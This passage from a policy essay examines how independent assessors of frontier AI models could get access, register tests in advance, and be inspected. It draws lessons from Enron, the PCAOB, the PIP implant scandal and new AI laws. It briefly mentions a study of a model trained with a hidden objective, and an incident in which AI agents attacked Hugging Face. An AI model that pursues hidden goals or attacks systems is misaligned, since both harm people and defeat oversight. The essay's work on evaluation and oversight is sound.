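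The public still can't follow all of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's post, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

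This is a reasonable concern, since a report on the danger of rapid progress should not speed up that progress. But METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. A second assessor with access to the same material could reduce that reliance without making anything public.

### How much access assessors get

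An assessor can check only the links it can reach. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access. They suggest matching the level to how much a new model can do that earlier ones could not:

- AL1 lets the assessor question the model and gives it minimal information. This may be enough for a minor update.
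- AL2 adds limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, along with substantial information about how the company built and tested it. This would suit a significantly more capable model.
- AL3 gives full access to the internals, including the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information. This would suit a very large jump in ability, or a release that depends on the assessor's findings.

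The main argument for more access is that it reduces false negatives, where the assessor misses a dangerous ability that the model has. A safety filter may block an answer that the model could have given. Query limits may leave the assessor too few attempts for a reliable result. An assessor who can read the model's reasoning can also tell a refusal from a real failure, which look the same in the final score. More time and information can also reduce false alarms, because the assessor can try to reproduce a surprising result before reporting it.

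Charnock and colleagues base this case on earlier research and did not run an experiment comparing access levels, so their work doesn't show how many more dangers AL3 would reveal than AL1. They also acknowledge risks, such as that an assessor can use word probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and that one working for several companies could carry knowledge between them. They believe companies can manage most of these risks with restricted accounts, contracts and supervised rooms, as other industries do.

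Assessors have often had little time to test a model. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. To repeat a test later, an assessor also needs the same version of the model, but companies often replace or withdraw old versions. A company could keep each tested version available to assessors for a year or two at modest cost.

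Anthropic went much further in October 2026. It gave six METR employees laptops, office space and broadly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

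Under these terms, METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. METR can then describe what it removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. Anthropic's right to remove information is much narrower here than in METR's assessment of AI acceleration, whose terms let Anthropic remove anything non-public.

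METR is so far the only assessor with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers in Anthropic's system. Assessors in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Each report should state the assessor's tier, because readers can't tell from the assessor's name alone how much it could check.

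### Registering tests in advance

Even a perfect chain of evidence shows only that a particular test of a particular model gave a particular result, not that the test was valid or that other tests agreed. A builder could run 20 tests, keep flawless records of them all, and publish only the three that went well, with every hash and signature correct.

A public register of planned tests would make the other 17 visible. Before testing begins, the builder or assessor would enter each planned test, with the model version, the number of runs and a hash of the questions and scoring rule. Afterwards it would add the result or explain why it abandoned the test. Registration would also stop anyone from making several secret commitments and revealing only the best one. An outside body should keep the register so that nobody with a stake in the results can delete an entry.

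Medicine has used registers in this way since 2005, when leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling the first patient. AI companies can announce results without a journal, so someone else would have to require registration. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer could do this by ignoring safety results from unregistered tests.

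AI tests are much easier to rehearse than drug trials, which can take years. Suppose a builder privately runs six tests in an afternoon and its model passes three. It could then register only those three, run them again and show a perfect record. An AAL-4 audit might detect the rehearsal, but Brundage and co-authors do not expect such audits before late 2027. Until then, registration will work best when an outside assessor holds the questions, because the builder cannot rehearse with questions it has never seen.

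Builders also test their models constantly during training, and registering every quick check would waste effort. The rule could instead cover any test of a version the company may release, if the company intends to use the result in a public claim or a safety decision. A company could still relabel a test as a quick check after a bad result, so assessors would need to compare the register with the company's internal logs from time to time.

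## Who checks the assessors

An assessor with full access to a builder's records can still be careless, mistaken or too friendly with the builder. Customers who cannot test a model themselves usually cannot judge the assessor's work either, so somebody else has to check it. That checker might be careless too and need its own checker, and so on in an endless chain that philosophers call a regress. If nobody can trust a checker until another has approved it, nobody can ever trust a test result.

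In practice the chain of checkers can stop, because each one only has to catch some of the mistakes that earlier checkers missed. After two or three good reviews, few mistakes may be left. Reviews can also be cheap, because reading an assessment takes less time than doing one. If each review costs a tenth as much as the work it reviews, even an endless series of reviews adds only about 11% to the cost of the first assessment.

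Reviewers who share an assessor's outlook tend to overlook the same faults, so reviewers add most when they use different methods or gain something by finding the assessor's mistakes.

### Accreditors who inspect one another

In most industries, a testing laboratory shows its competence by getting accredited. The accreditor's staff read the laboratory's procedures, check its employees' qualifications and watch them carry out a test. The laboratory also takes part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results. Accreditation covers only the kinds of test on a published list. The accreditor returns at intervals to reassess the laboratory.

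Accreditors check one another, which avoids the need for an endless chain of higher authorities. EU law allows each member state one national accreditor, which must be non-profit and may not compete with the organisations it accredits. Teams from other countries' accreditors inspect it, and if it fails, other countries may stop recognising the certificates that depend on it. Having only one accreditor per country makes it hard for a laboratory to shop for a lenient one. But accreditors may go easy on one another, because the one they inspect this year may inspect them next year.

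According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing proficiency tests from forensic science, where organisers can mix test cases into a laboratory's routine work without telling staff which cases are tests.

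In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had much less access to the model and its training data, did not. An organiser could test AI assessors in the same way, by giving them models with planted flaws, provided all of them had equal access.

Planting more flaws makes it easier to tell good assessors from poor ones. Suppose a good assessor finds 80% of planted flaws and a poor one finds 40%. With five flaws, the poor assessor will do at least as well as the good one about 14% of the time, but with 20 flaws this falls to less than 1%.

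### Enron and the inspection of auditors

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen could have lost more than the audit fee if its auditors upset Enron's managers.

Around the time Enron collapsed, large accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and none had ever failed such a review. Deloitte reviewed Andersen's practice in that period and gave it a clean report. Rivals can review each other well when they gain from finding mistakes, but these firms had more to gain from being lenient.

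Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It bars auditors from selling several other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. The company still pays for its audit, but a committee of independent directors now hires the auditor and sets the fee, instead of the managers whose accounts the auditor examines. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.

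The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget, which was about $400 million for 2025 and about $362 million for 2026. Most of the money comes from compulsory fees on companies with publicly traded shares and on brokers. A company's fee depends on its size, so it cannot save money by choosing a more lenient auditor.

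The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Its inspectors choose some audits, read the files and question the auditors. They then publish a report that names the audit firm but not its clients.

In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits it examined, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest American firms, the figure was 20%, down from 26%. An auditor can approve accurate accounts without doing enough work, so these figures don't measure how many companies' accounts were wrong. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The figures are still high for a profession that has been inspected for two decades, but without inspections nobody outside the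 firms would know them.

Some evidence suggests that inspection improves auditing. In a 2016 paper, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that admitted the PCAOB's inspectors with those in countries that did not. Auditors who could expect an inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls. China first gave the PCAOB full access in 2022, after a US law put Chinese companies at risk of removal from US stock exchanges. At the first two firms they visited, inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of eight audits.

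Sampling only works if the firm being inspected doesn't know the sample in advance. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former PCAOB staff helped KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG revised some of the files before the inspections. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in its own training exams.

Kalkar and colleagues propose similar inspections for independent verification organisations (IVOs). An oversight body that does no evaluations of its own would examine randomly chosen cases, high-stakes cases and cases that had drawn credible complaints. An IVO whose conclusion was unsupported would have to repeat the work at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new work.

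The share of assessments that inspectors need to examine depends on the penalty for careless work. Suppose an assessor saves $0.2 million by working carelessly but would lose $10 million if exposed, and inspectors who examine a careless assessment detect the carelessness 80% of the time. They need to examine only about one assessment in 40 to make careful work cheaper for the assessor. If exposure costs $745,000, the fine that FTX's accountants faced, they need to examine about one in three. AI companies may commission only a few dozen major assessments a year, so inspectors could reasonably examine all of them.

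### The PIP breast implants

About 300,000 women worldwide received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). In March 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing and making the implants. TÜV Rheinland is a notified body, a certifier that an EU country designates to assess risky products before manufacturers can sell them.

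TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered employees to hide the truth from the certifier. In 2013, a French court sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud.

Courts found it harder to decide what the certifier owed to patients. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could claim damages.

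National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one woman's claim in 2017, but in 2020 it accepted in a different case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The company has maintained that PIP deceived it too. It could have been both deceived and negligent, if a more careful assessor would have discovered the fraud.

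The EU rewrote the rules in a regulation that took effect in 2021. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers at least once a year, and at least one visit every five years must be unannounced. For the riskiest devices, including breast implants, they must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that a manufacturer has bought enough approved material for the number of devices it made. Checking purchases could have exposed PIP, because a company that buys too little medical silicone must be filling some implants with something else.

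An AI assessor could similarly compare a company's computing records with the training and test runs it has declared. A large amount of unexplained computing would suggest an undeclared run. The assessor could also carry out the equivalent of a surprise visit by opening an ordinary customer account and testing the model the public uses.

The stricter rules also reduced the number of notified bodies and caused long delays. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. AI already has few qualified assessors, so a regulator that suddenly raised the entry requirements could be left with almost none.

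### Why a certified management system is not a certified model

PIP held a certificate for its quality system while it sold dangerous implants. AI companies can now get a comparable certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited auditing firm, had certified it.

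ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers that issue these certificates. It adds AI-specific rules to a general standard for bodies that certify management systems, so a certifier that has only worked with office procedures cannot simply extend its business to AI. An accreditor uses 42006 to check the certifier, and the certifier uses 42001 to check the company, but none of the three has to test whether a model is safe.

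Suppose a company's procedure requires it to test each model for biological weapons risk before release, with a pass mark the company chose. The certifier can confirm that the test took place, that trained staff ran it and that the right manager approved the result. It does not have to decide whether the test is valid or the pass mark is strict enough. The company can then release a dangerous model without breaking its own procedures, and can release more models under the same certificate. The general standard accounts for this limit by forbidding companies from displaying the certifier's mark in a way that implies a product has passed.

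The certificate still has some value, because a company that cannot say who is responsible for safety, or keeps no record of its tests, should fail the audit. The first European AI standard, on quality management, has the same strengths and limit.

### Liability and repeated tests

Courts can check assessors without a permanent oversight body, because people who suffer harm have a reason to look for the assessor's mistakes. Liability also encourages care before anything goes wrong, but only up to the amount the assessor can pay. Suppose an assessor has $5 million, and an extra test costing $500,000 would reduce the chance of missing a $1 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The test would prevent $10 million in expected harm but save the assessor only $50,000 in expected liability, so the assessor has little financial reason to run it.

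Requiring assessors to carry insurance would help, since an insurer facing a larger loss would want to inspect their work. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, donated to AVERI because it saw audits as a way to check compliance with standards it was writing.

Severe penalties can also backfire. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002 after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that year. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. By then only four very large accounting firms remained, and Scholl notes that governments have since avoided destroying another for fear of concentrating the market further. An AI regulator with only three qualified assessors might be just as reluctant to close one.

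A second assessor who repeats the test can sometimes find a mistake before it causes harm. This works best if the second assessor gains from finding an error and the first cannot retaliate. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputed findings to a panel of IVOs that had no part in the original work, and pay the panel from the reserve in their proposed fund. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the clearinghouse proposal, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so others can judge the quality of the work.

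Repeating an investigation can be expensive. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. A second team could make its check more independent by paying for its own computing and using another company's model. If it used the same model as METR, a weakness in that model could mislead both teams in the same way.

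### What AI laws require

Several new laws make a public authority responsible for choosing or registering AI assessors. Others require an assessment without settling who is qualified to do it.

| Rule | Who approves the assessor | Who must use one | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody | Agency must have criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register with the same agency | Nobody, but unregistered auditors may not offer audits covered by the law | 1 January 2029 |
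| Illinois SB 315 | No named body | Large frontier developers, every year | 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection, which may approve up to five | Nobody | Pilot passed in May 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Department of Commerce | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Only proposed, in July 2026 |
| White House accord | No public body | Six companies that signed voluntarily | Auditor promised by the end of December 2026 |
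| EU AI Act and code of practice | Builders appoint evaluators; the AI Office plans to score them | Builders of the most capable general-purpose models, with exceptions | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

California's SB 813 is less demanding than it may sound. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to develop its application rules and criteria by January 2028, but does not require it to approve any IVOs by then. A company may choose and pay the IVO that assesses it, as long as the company does not control the IVO and the payment does not depend on the result. IVO applicants propose their own tests and methods, so the assessors will own part of the measurement standard.

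Builders will have some influence over the criteria for their own assessors, because the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency makes the final decision and must publish its criteria, so outsiders can see whether the criteria favour the industry.

The companion law, AB 1405, deals more with auditors' conduct. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, or carry out an audit if their interests would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. The legislative history in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. Under the final version, they can seek a job there as soon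 as the audit ends.

The laws also differ on how much a good report helps a company in court. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given companies civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That immunity would have given companies a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit done to an identified standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

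Connecticut lets a company use its verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would instead give assessors immunity except for wilful misconduct (both provisions are listed in Kalkar et al.). This immunity would remove much of the pressure that liability puts on careless assessors, although without it assessors might be unable to afford insurance.

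Illinois law requires audits but names no authority to approve the auditors, who must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. If the audited company pays the fee, somebody will have to decide what financial independence means. A compulsory audit can also become a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement.

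The EU requires the builders of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks themselves. Its code of practice asks signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies some reason to limit their search.

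The EU's AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July 2026, and the European Commission published the office's provisional response in October. The office chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some future assessors probably helped shape the system that will score them. For most high-risk uses, such as hiring software, the AI Act lets builders carry out the required conformity assessment themselves.

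### California's November recommendations

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report prepared with advice from four outside experts. It recommends compulsory independent testing for the largest AI developers. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into test procedures, carry out continuing assessments and give regulators unredacted findings. None of the plan can bind a company without new legislation.

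CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the report also suggests that the state consider having officials assign assessments to IVOs, instead of letting AI companies hire them. This suggestion is weaker than the report's recommendation to license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or competence. Licensing alone would not relieve auditors of the "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies that METR's Rif Saurous had described at a state senate hearing the month before.

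Another recommendation is to add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors and spend the money on a public computing service. A percentage surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to the price of a quick one. A charge based on the size of the AI company would avoid this.

The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the plan tries to make sure audits assess risk accurately and aren't just for show. Its success will depend heavily on whether the legislature gives the state power to assign and inspect the audits.

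### The dispute over licensed private assessors

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an influential case for licensed private regulators in 2023. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to regulate AI in detail, and that companies should not regulate themselves. They therefore proposed that a government set the outcomes it wants and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private firms. These firms would compete to achieve the outcomes better and more cheaply, and the government would withdraw the licences of those that failed.

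Hadfield also advised California on its November report, and Clark works for a company that such a scheme would regulate. The problem they address is still real, because a government agency paying ordinary public salaries will struggle to hire enough people who understand the newest models.

Fathom's version is voluntary and offers companies that opt in some protection from liability. Scholl points out that, unlike Hadfield and Clark's plan, it also gives private regulators no way to impose meaningful penalties on a company while keeping it as a client. An IVO that can only refuse certification must either do nothing or lose a customer.

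Scholl's main objection is that IVOs will compete for AI companies' business by being fast and cheap, and will check only what the government's minimum rules require. He doubts that customers will stop this. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because they could be inside when it burns. If an AI system fails, most of the harm may fall on people other than the company that bought it, and that company may see light oversight as a sign that the builder concentrates on useful features.

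The obvious answer is to assign IVOs at random, as Gujarat's regulator did with pollution auditors. Scholl argues that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests, since an IVO would get the same work however good its methods were. This is a strong objection to a purely random system.

But IVOs can compete on how well they find problems instead of competing for the builder's approval. Suppose a regulator has 30 assessments a year to assign among three IVOs. It could guarantee each IVO eight, choosing the companies at random, and give the remaining six to whichever IVO found the most planted flaws in blind tests. At $1 million per assessment, the best IVO would earn an extra $6 million, and the builder would have no say in which IVO assessed it. The planted flaws would have to change every year, or IVOs would learn to find those and little else.

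Several other design features would help to answer Scholl's objection:

| Feature | What it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Compulsory assessment | A builder avoids scrutiny by staying out of the scheme |
| A regulator or separate fund chooses the IVO | A builder shops for leniency |
| Inspectors examine a sample of finished work | An IVO does the minimum because nobody will look |
| A ban on selling other services to assessed companies | An IVO softens a report to protect a larger consulting contract |
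| Penalties between a warning and loss of licence | A regulator overlooks failures because closing an IVO is too drastic |

SB 813 requires none of the first three, although California's November report recommends the first and suggests that the state consider the second. Some builders may be willing to give up control of payment. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed paying evaluators from pooled money instead of directly.

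Better incentives do not answer Scholl's other objection, which is about politics. Andrew Freedman of Fathom hopes that independent assessors can "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Scholl replies that vaccines are safe, but that this fact has not protected them from politics. The PCAOB has faced political pressure too. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish it and transfer its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the Senate left this out of the final law. That July, the commission's chairman asked the head of the PCAOB to resign, and she did.

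No democracy can place an outside body permanently beyond its legislature's reach, and voters should be able to remove regulators that perform badly. An AI oversight body can make political interference easier to notice by publishing its inspection results, reasons for suspending an IVO and the evidence it used. Researchers, journalists and rival assessors could then check its decisions without having to trust the body or the politicians who appointed its members.
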